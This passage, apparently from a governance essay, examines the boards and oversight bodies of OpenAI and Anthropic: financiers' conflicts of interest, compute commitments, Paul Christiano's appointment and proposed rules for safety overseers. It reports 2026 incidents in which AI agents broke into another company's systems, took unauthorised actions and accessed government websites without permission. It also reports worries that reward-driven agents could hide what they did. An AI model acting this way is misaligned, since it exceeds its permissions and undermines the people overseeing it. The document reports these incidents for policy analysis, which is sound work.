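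OpenAI is still private. In February it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended its latest round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Much of this money will pay for computing. The figures below for signed contracts come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

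| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Signed computing contracts | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Part it cannot cancel | Mostly undisclosed | $441.7 billion |

These totals are rough because some of the contracts set only a maximum, and the totals include that maximum. Using the prospectus, Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments higher, at roughly $900 billion. OpenAI has no public filing to check its figure against.

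Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the next seven to ten years. It owes this money only as the three companies deliver the cloud capacity, but it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Fixed bills make it more expensive to delay a model out of caution. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. If the directors delayed a new model by two months, the company would lose the model's revenue for that time and still have to pay nearly $12 billion. It could use the computers for older models, research or more safety tests in the meantime.

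For now Anthropic can afford such a delay. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. Together these sums are about three and a half times the year's commitments. OpenAI is more exposed because it is still raising money, and an investor who disliked a decision by its overseers could decline to invest.

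### OpenAI's financiers

Lawrence Summers, the economist and former Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 under the deal that brought Sam Altman back. Following the reorganisation in October 2025, he sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's for a few weeks. He resigned that November, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

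Summers's resignation illustrates a risk of appointing people for their standing, because OpenAI lost the benefit of his standing within days, for reasons unconnected to AI. It is not evidence of a dispute over safety. Summers was a Harvard professor who had advised several financial firms, but he did not head a bank or a supplier. If he favoured investors, his outlook is a more likely reason than any stake his employer had in OpenAI.

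Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined in January 2025 and also sits on both boards, has a much clearer current stake. He runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in power plants and data centres and belongs to the asset manager BlackRock. In 2024 the two firms formed a partnership with Microsoft and others to finance AI infrastructure, and a year later the partnership agreed to buy a data centre company for about $40 billion.

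Ogunlesi's firm gains when AI companies build more, no matter which company does it. The firm might hardly suffer if OpenAI lost customers to a competitor, but it could suffer badly if all the developers agreed to slow down. The research on drug committees found less bias among scientists with ties to several competing companies, but that offers little reassurance here because the competing AI companies all want more data centres.

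In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two more financiers were joining both boards: David Vélez, founder and head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of BNY, a bank that holds securities for other investors. The chair, Bret Taylor, said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). According to NeoFeed, OpenAI wanted people who had led large listed companies because it may go public itself, perhaps in 2027.

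Both banks are OpenAI customers. BNY made a multi-year agreement in 2025 to use OpenAI's models in its in-house AI platform, and Nubank has used them in customer service. Customers want good models early and cheaply, but a bank would also suffer if a model leaked account details or helped thieves break into its systems. Vince and Vélez might therefore be stricter than their colleagues about cybersecurity. Their banks' interests would give them less reason to worry about a model that endangered people in ways unrelated to banking.

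BNY might also earn fees if OpenAI hired it to help administer a share or bond issue. That would give Vince a second kind of stake, closer to the one Güner and colleagues studied among bankers on company boards.

If nobody else had left since Summers, the two appointments brought the company's board to nine members and the Foundation's to ten, and Paul Christiano became the Foundation's eleventh in September. A third of the company's directors now come from finance, and the board's co-option share, counted from 2019, has risen from 71 to 78 per cent. Unless the Safety and Security Committee's membership had changed since Summers left, none of the three financiers was on it when Vélez and Vince arrived. They would still have a say if the full board had to choose a new committee member.

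### Anthropic's economist and executives

Ben Bernanke works at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He has no equity in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time. But those limits don't cover ties to other firms. In 2015 he became an adviser to the hedge fund Citadel and the bond manager Pimco. If he still advises either, he has ties to a firm that may trade in the shares or debt of AI companies and their suppliers.

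Bernanke's outlook probably matters more. He studied how bank failures deepened the Great Depression, and later led the Federal Reserve while it rescued financial firms. That background could make him quick to notice a model that threatens payments or jobs. It could also make him worry about what would happen if Anthropic failed, since its suppliers have built data centres expecting hundreds of billions of dollars from it. He might come to see keeping the company solvent as part of protecting the public, and so see a long safety delay as a danger too.

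The directors Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan are business leaders rather than financiers. Hastings ran Netflix for more than 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to Anthropic. He left Microsoft's board in 2012, long before Microsoft became a supplier and shareholder of Anthropic. His old directorship alone gives him no current stake in Microsoft, though any shares he kept would. He gave $50 million to Bowdoin College for work on AI and society, which suggests he cares about more than Anthropic's profits.

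Narasimhan's position is more complicated because he still runs Novartis. Drug companies are natural customers for Anthropic, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists Novartis's competitor Lilly among the case studies in the share filing. Anthropic has also opened its own life sciences laboratory. Narasimhan could have to vote on a sale that helps a Novartis competitor, or on research that overlaps with Novartis's work.

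His career could also make him stricter. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials, and someone used to that may be hard to persuade that a few weeks of testing is enough for a new model.

Anthropic's board has nobody from Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley, the banks that led its share sale. It also has nobody from Capital Group or from GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that helped lead its previous funding round (GIC, 2026). So the conflict of interest that Güner and colleagues measured is easier to find at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

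### Suppliers without a seat

Amazon, Google and Nvidia have no representative on Anthropic's board, and their non-voting shares give them no say in who sits there. Nvidia can still decide which customers get scarce chips first. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and Rijo describe the rights Amazon and Google have under their contracts. The table includes Google's terms after the November share sale.

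| Supplier | What it provides | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Computing, and up to $10 billion of further funding | Defer the funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets |
| Amazon | Computing, and up to $15 billion of further funding | Hold back money until Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| Broadcom | Chips to rent, and up to $42 billion of credit for the rent | Charge 13 per cent interest instead of 9 during a breach |
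| SpaceXAI | Computing worth up to $120.5 billion | Cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Google's targets are the most directly connected to safety decisions. If the directors held back an important model for long enough, revenue could fall short and Google could defer its funding. This leverage is weak while Anthropic has more than twenty times that amount in cash, but it would be much stronger if the cash were running out.

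SpaceXAI's right to cancel is more serious. The company is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX and develops models that compete with Claude. Anthropic expects to spend about $3.1 billion a month on the capacity once all of it is available. SpaceXAI could then withdraw a large amount of computing power with three months' notice, although it would lose a very large customer.

Amazon and Google have even more reason to avoid a break. At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $220 billion and Google's about $200 billion, so any action that damaged the company would reduce the value of their shares. In Casciaro and Piskorski's terms, mutual dependence is high. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in OpenAI, so they could sell computing power there if Anthropic slowed down.

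A board seat would restrict these suppliers in some ways, since an Amazon executive on Anthropic's board would have to stay out of decisions about Amazon's contracts. Amazon can pursue its own interests when it negotiates as a supplier. Counting only the financiers and suppliers on the board could therefore miss the outsiders with the most influence over the company. No public evidence shows that any of them has used a contract to affect a safety decision.

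### How the flotation affects the overseers

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose more about its overseers and suppliers. Its October filing included many of its supply and financing contracts and the previously private agreement that governs the Trust. Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts, including Google's revenue targets, so outsiders know that a long delay could affect the funding but not how long the delay would have to be.

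The filings don't reveal every conflict of interest either. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's partners had told US regulators that year. Only four of 18 business ties were named in both. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a company that runs computer networks, although Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it. If a director owned Akamai shares, a reader of the prospectus would have no reason to suspect a conflict.

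The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. In a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Investors could sue the directors for being too cautious, and a charity or a group of worried employees could buy enough shares to sue them for being reckless.

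Pressure also comes from the share price. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, the company would have to announce it within four business days, and the market would react at once. A sharp fall might frighten employees who own shares and make the overseers look foolish before anyone knew whether they were right. But Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised from investors, because anyone who sold shares in protest would be selling them to another investor.

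Investors knew about the Trust when they bought, because Anthropic described it on the first page of the prospectus. The shares sold for $83, above Anthropic's estimate of $70 to $78. Investors may have thought that careful oversight would protect the business. They may also have expected the trustees never to do anything expensive, or wanted to profit from Anthropic's growth badly enough not to care about the Trust.

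### Standing with investors

A financier on an oversight body might give it the credibility with investors that OpenAI's directors lacked in November 2023. If Anthropic's trustees wanted to remove a director who always sided with management, Bernanke could explain the decision to large shareholders, and many of them would listen. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him "a rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question.

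He might also help before a dispute became public. If an executive told the overseers that delaying a model would make Anthropic lose its funding from Google, someone who understood the contract could reply that the delay put at most $10 billion at risk and that the company had plenty of cash. The overseers would then depend less on management for information, which would extend their reach.

Bankers and economists who have spent their careers judging companies by revenue and share prices may keep doing so as directors. Directors see these numbers every quarter, but no report would show a disaster that oversight prevented. A listed company's directors also spend a lot of time on accounts, disclosures and lawsuits, so they could neglect safety for lack of meeting time, without deciding that it mattered less.

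Some of the companies' statements fit this worry. Taylor attributed the bank chiefs' appointments to OpenAI's growing business. When Narasimhan joined Anthropic, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said it appoints directors who will see that the company "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". Shah's description is close to what the law requires of a public benefit corporation, so it doesn't show that the trustees had changed their minds.

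Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and was written to make the company sound as normal as possible. But lawyers write such filings for investors, and the filings are poor evidence of what trustees say to one another.

The public record so far supports the worry that board appointments co-opt safety oversight better than the hope that they extend its reach, but only as an explanation of why OpenAI chose its bankers. OpenAI's stated reasons were about growth and experience running public companies, and two of the three financiers now on its boards lead banks that buy its products. The evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. Bernanke has no equity, and the company said it wanted his help in understanding how AI will affect workers and economies, which is part of its public mission.

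There is no public example at either company of a financier persuading the overseers to accept more danger, or protecting them from angry investors. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic's overseers can afford to be strict while the company has this much cash, so a shortage of money will not be a good excuse for accepting a weak safety case in the coming year.

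## Safety researchers on the boards and what the overseers have decided

AI companies need some goodwill from safety researchers, who can turn regulators and the companies' own engineers against them. Giving a prominent critic a board seat could therefore be cooptation in Selznick's sense, an attempt to avert a threat. It could also be the most direct way to improve oversight, because the critic probably understands the dangers better than most of the board.

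### How Paul Christiano came to OpenAI's board

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high score and had no long-term plan.

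Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work. Meanwhile, the company was preparing to release a new model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of the release two days later.

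Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee had already let Astra go ahead.

Until 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model could threaten people, and in 2023 he became one of Anthropic's first five trustees. He left the Trust in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates leading models before their release.

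Reports differ on Christiano's government job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), a Chinese news article, says he heads the centre and is keeping the post. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a republished TechCrunch story, cites OpenAI's announcement that he will keep advising the government but recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from model evaluations. The second account is more likely to be right because it relies on the company's own statement and gives the terms. Christiano's title at the institute in 2024 was head of AI safety, which could easily be mistaken for head of the institute.

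If the recusal works as described, it removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help evaluating every company's models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. His appointment may have improved OpenAI's oversight but weakened the government's.

### His reasons and reservations

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that people could lose control of AI very soon. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, any improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which can then find further improvements. He thought that six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

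He was also worried that companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Agents trained this way might undermine human control and hide what they had done if that earned more reward. He thought the recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

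Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because he could offer the committee expertise. He called his decision "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and told people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

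### Has OpenAI absorbed a critic?

The timing gives some reason for suspicion, because OpenAI appointed a famous pessimist within weeks of an embarrassing failure and six days after releasing its most dangerous model so far. 凤凰网 reports that some observers saw the appointment as a signal to regulators and the public that OpenAI's overseers would pay more attention to safety. Visible seats for outsiders served a similar purpose at the Tennessee Valley Authority. But if OpenAI wanted to reassure people, the new director was a poor choice, because he immediately told everyone not to treat his presence as evidence that the company was safe.

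He also became more alarmed in public after he joined. In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This was an informal remark on a podcast, so the apparent rise from 4 per cent may not mean much. OpenAI had more reason to dislike his call for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He said their security was too weak to prevent theft, so if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could use the stolen methods to get ahead.

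He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly a year, and said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had joined the board ten weeks earlier, and a director the company had co-opted would be unlikely to say this about it.

Still, ten weeks is a short time, and a board seat restricts a critic even if it doesn't change their mind. Christiano could publish anything he learned when he was outside the company, but as a director he has to keep the committee's discussions confidential. On the podcast he spoke as a private citizen and did not say where his colleagues stood. If the committee outvoted him on a release, he could resign in protest, but only once. If he stayed, the public would see a well-known sceptic among the company's overseers and might never learn that the others had overruled him.

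In return for these restrictions he gets a vote, which could matter a lot because the committee's only safety specialist before him was its chair, Zico Kolter. Kolter's research includes a 2023 study showing that automatically generated strings of text could make chatbots ignore their safety training. He also has a business tie to the industry, as a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses.

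If the other members are still Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, the committee now has five members, and three votes make a majority. Assume that each of those three has a one in five chance of agreeing to stop a popular product, and that they decide independently. Without Christiano, Kolter would have needed two of them to agree, which would happen about 10 per cent of the time. With Christiano's support he needs only one, and his chance rises to about 49 per cent. Real members persuade each other, but the example shows why this seat gives Christiano real power.

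### Anthropic's Trust without a safety specialist

While OpenAI's committee has added a safety researcher, Anthropic's Trust lost its only one and has not replaced him.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards | With a career in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First trustees: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zachary Robinson | 5 | 1 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 1 |
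| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 | 0 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 0 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 | 0 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 0 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 | 0 |

The change would be larger if the count included work related to catastrophic risk. Matheny had written about human extinction risk before he ran RAND, and Robinson led effective altruism organisations, so perhaps three of the first five trustees had worked on catastrophic risk or in a related area. None of the current four has, unless Stubbs's advice to the government on defence science counts.

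Christiano left for a government job 14 months before Fontaine arrived, which does not fit the simplest story of cooptation, in which people from defence and finance push the safety researchers out. But the trustees have made four appointments since then without choosing another safety researcher, and they still have an empty seat.

Mowshowitz had this in mind when he described the Trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust have moved in the same direction. In 2023 Anthropic said it had looked for people with a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits and trajectory. It expected the Trust to deal mainly with extreme events, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. When Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic instead quoted Shah on "a world where AI adoption by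 governments and institutions is accelerating rapidly". That might be an early sign that the Trust's focus is changing, though an announcement naturally emphasises the new member's strengths.

The trustees can reasonably argue that their main job is to choose directors and judge how well they do, and that a safety researcher may have no special talent for that. Anthropic already employs many safety researchers and hardly any former central bankers. But the safety researchers work for Dario Amodei, and a trustee who can't tell whether a safety report is any good has to rely on the people who wrote it.

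None of the four directors the Trust has elected made a career in AI safety either. When Vas Narasimhan joined, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei praising his record of getting new technology to people "safely and at scale", though the company's managers would want scale anyway.

### Decisions by overseers and by management

The table lists the main public decisions affecting safety at the two companies since OpenAI set up its committee in 2024. It leaves out the dispute with the Pentagon and what Anthropic did under government orders.

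| Date | Decision | Who acted, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases its reasoning model o1 | Management; the committee reviewed the safety assessment |
| 2024 to April 2026 | Anthropic's Trust elects Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan | Overseers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its safety framework | Management |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development | Management, with the board's approval required |
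| Summer 2026 | Both companies pause some training | Management |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | Management; the committee could have stopped it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Management, after its researchers raised concerns |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | The chief executive announced it |

Only the Trust's elections were clearly the overseers' own decisions. Nobody has reported that the committee stopped or delayed a release, or that the trustees removed a director. In a 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

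The release of Astra would be the most revealing case if the committee's records were public. Its members had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for a model at the Critical level, only weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, so members could draw on some outside evidence. It is not publicly known whether any member objected or made the company add safeguards first. According to Ammon News, Kolter had made no public comment on the security incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's views.

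GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company holding back a model. OpenAI said on 28 September that it was delaying the release because its researchers had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission.

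The second pause came less than three weeks after Christiano joined the committee, but the evidence does not show that he caused it. OpenAI had already paused training in August, before he joined, and an executive gave the public explanation in September. Christiano may have encouraged the second pause or made it easier to defend.

Employees probably had more to do with the summer's pauses. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The companies also asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review the incidents. An oversight committee could have commissioned the review, but the companies announced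 it as their own.

Voluntary pauses have a weakness, because the managers who start one can also decide when it ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the slowdown but told Nolan that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Changes to the safety frameworks

Each company has a written framework that sets out which safeguards a model must have, based on its dangerous abilities. These frameworks are a good place to look for signs of reorientation.

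OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Proposed revisions go through the same process as releases, so the Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions. There is no public sign that the committee objected.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when, Semafor reported, it replaced a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy with a more flexible approach. The company had committed to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

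Since its first version in 2023, Anthropic's policy has required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the overseers had a formal part in this decision unless the company ignored its own rules. Semafor also reports that an unnamed board member defended the new approach, not wanting the company "tying" itself "to the mast". The Trust's directors did not yet have a majority, but the three trustees could have objected in public or threatened to replace directors who voted for the change, and as far as anyone knows they did neither.

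Competition explains both revisions better than the influence of generals or bankers does. The Pentagon and the banks may have welcomed faster development, but the companies' stated reason was that other developers might not be careful. Managers could have reached that conclusion with any board. The revisions are better evidence that overseers tolerated a lower standard than that people from a particular background introduced it.

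Anthropic's current policy gives the overseers one important check. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible because that argument is the most tempting one for a company in a race.

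This approval goes beyond the Trust's power to choose directors, although it depends on a company policy that the board can rewrite. The approval is also the strongest reason to have a safety researcher among the trustees. Someone has to estimate how dangerous Anthropic's model is, how dangerous the alternatives are and how much difference Anthropic's restraint would make. An economist may be good at reasoning about the effect of restraint, but not at judging whether a model hid its abilities during a test.

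### Who decided on the November delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage on the delay, which starts with "We recently decided". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

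The CEO does not say in this passage who "we" were, or mention the board or the Trust. Under the policy Sharma describes, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could probably have made the decision without the Trust. The CEO also had his own reasons, since he had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Most likely, management decided and the overseers agreed or did not object.

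The directors very likely knew, because Anthropic was selling shares to the public that month and directors can be liable if a prospectus leaves out something important. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, apart from letting outside evaluators in. Within about a month it had slowed down by itself. A director may have pushed for the change, or Amodei may have had more freedom once the shares were sold. No public evidence supports either explanation.

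Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. The trustees could help settle the doubts by asking for the training schedule from before the decision and publishing a short statement on it. Their statement should be more credible than Amodei's because they have no career at the company to protect.

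Others thought it was too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A strict overseer applying that standard would have demanded far more than six weeks.

### The veto that nobody uses

The overseers may have more influence than this record shows, because a committee with a credible veto may seldom need to use it. If OpenAI's staff know that Kolter's committee would reject a model with weak monitoring, they will improve the monitoring before they ask for approval, or postpone the release themselves. The public then sees an executive announce a delay, as it would if the committee had no influence. Overseers may also prevail in private, and the company has no reason to disclose that it wanted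 to release something they thought unsafe.

The longer a committee goes without a public clash with management, the less reason an observer has to think it is strict. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the committee is equally likely to be strict or a rubber stamp. A rubber stamp never clashes with management, while a strict committee has some chance of a public clash at each major release. The table shows the probability the observer should assign to the committee being strict after a given number of releases without a public clash.

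| Quiet releases | If a strict committee clashes visibly 10% of the time | If it clashes visibly 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 37% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 40% |

Twenty releases without a visible clash would be strong evidence of a rubber stamp in the first case and weak evidence in the second. OpenAI is probably closer to the second case, because its committee keeps its proceedings confidential and can ask for changes before a launch date is public. The lack of a visible clash is even weaker evidence about Anthropic's trustees, who have no regular vote on releases and fewer occasions to clash with the company publicly.

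A veto can have this hidden effect only if managers expect the overseers to use it and survive the consequences. What happened to the directors who dismissed Altman casts doubt on that. Amodei and Altman have both called for slower development, so they might have ordered the same pauses without a committee above them.

Internal messages would show whether a company's staff fear the committee's veto or consider it irrelevant. An email in which a product manager postpones a launch because "the committee will never accept this" would be stronger evidence than public announcements. Elon Musk's lawsuit made similar messages about OpenAI's old board public, but only two and a half years after the events.

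## Rules that could keep the reach and limit the reorientation

Keeping every banker and general off a safety governance body would prevent some conflicts of interest, but the body would also lose their knowledge and their ability to persuade others. Narrower rules can address a single step, such as who gets a seat or what members learn once they have one. The evidence for most of these rules is only indirect, because AI companies have hardly tried them.

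### Bans on current stakes, and recusal

A ban on current stakes affects whom a member favours. Evidence from the drug committee votes supports the ban mainly for members with ties to a single company, because their bias was clearest. The ban also excludes some candidates, since the people who know an industry best usually own part of it or work in it.

Recusal is a milder rule that suits a single contract but not a stake that bears on every release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, says that Adam D'Angelo, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. D'Angelo could stay out of a vote on the contract. But a safety committee that often delays models may also reduce OpenAI's need for chips, so if he still owns the shares, selling them would be a better remedy.

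On a small committee, recusal can also help management by making a release harder to stop. In the earlier example of OpenAI's five-member committee, Kolter and Christiano needed one of the other three members to vote with them to stop a release, and had a 49 per cent chance of getting that vote. If one of those three is recused over a conflict and the threshold remains three votes, the chance falls to 36 per cent. A substitute member would avoid this.

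The OpenAI Foundation has its own financial stake in OpenAI, a 26 per cent share that funds its charity. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, and would keep that power if it sold the 26 per cent. It could therefore sell some of its shares and invest the money elsewhere, which would leave it with less to lose from a cautious decision, though it would give up part of any later rise in OpenAI's value.

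### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period forbids overseers to take a job with the company for, say, two years after they leave their oversight role. It is meant to keep the hope of a future job from biasing them, though there is little evidence that it does bias them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's Trust to its management shows that the Trust had no such rule or that somebody waived it. An enforced rule would have kept Anthropic from hiring an executive it wanted, and it might discourage some good candidates from becoming trustees.

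The rule should apply as soon as an overseer and a company discuss a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a standard that a group of AI evaluators wrote for their own independence, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. An evaluator could be negotiating a salary with a company while testing its model and still pass the check. An overseer should have to report any approach from the company and stop voting until the talks have ended.

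OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, already includes cool-off periods in its protocols for the outside groups that will examine OpenAI's models from inside the company.

### Reserved seats and fixed terms

Reserving seats for people with a career in AI safety affects both who is selected and what happens in the boardroom, because a specialist can tell when a summary leaves something out. The study of drug committees, which found that expertise predicted votes better than money did, gives this some support. Two seats would probably be much more useful than one, because a lone specialist has nobody to confirm a technical objection, even though Westphal and Milton's survey suggests that being in a minority does not itself silence directors.

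Many qualified people have worked for an AI company or taken money from one, so a strict ban on stakes would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Someone must also decide who counts as a specialist. If the company decides, it can fill the seat with a researcher who thinks its models are safe enough.

Fixed terms protect members from people who want to remove them. If five members serve single five-year terms and one term ends each year, anyone who wants to replace a majority must wait for three terms to end. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so the whole Trust could change within a year. The trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Longer terms would make those consultations less frequent.

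The same protection covers a member who has become too lenient with the company, so the body needs a way to remove people for serious misconduct. Terms also don't stop people from leaving early. Two of Anthropic's first five trustees had left by April 2024. A founder who runs the company for twenty years will outlast several rounds of overseers, even if their terms are carefully staggered.

### The overseers' own staff and budget

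Giving overseers a staff that answers to them would improve the information they get, and it may do more good than any other rule here. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied on two executives for nearly all their evidence against Altman. A few analysts who could read test results and interview engineers could have checked the complaints before the directors acted.

Ten analysts at a million dollars each would cost $10 million a year, about what Anthropic's computing commitments cost it in 75 minutes. Choosing whom to hire would be harder than paying them. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency's own agricultural staff, who had ties to the colleges, were largely responsible for moving policy towards the farm lobby. Analysts who expect to return to jobs at the company could similarly move a safety committee towards the company's interests, so the cooling-off rule should cover them too.

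Both companies' overseers already have some right to resources. The Trust's 2023 agreement let trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, but Anthropic could refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or if the expense was clearly unreasonable. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger right on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to lend the Foundation staff and services free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. But most of that board also sits on the company's board, so most of the directors deciding the dispute would also represent the company.

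### Disclosure and its side effects

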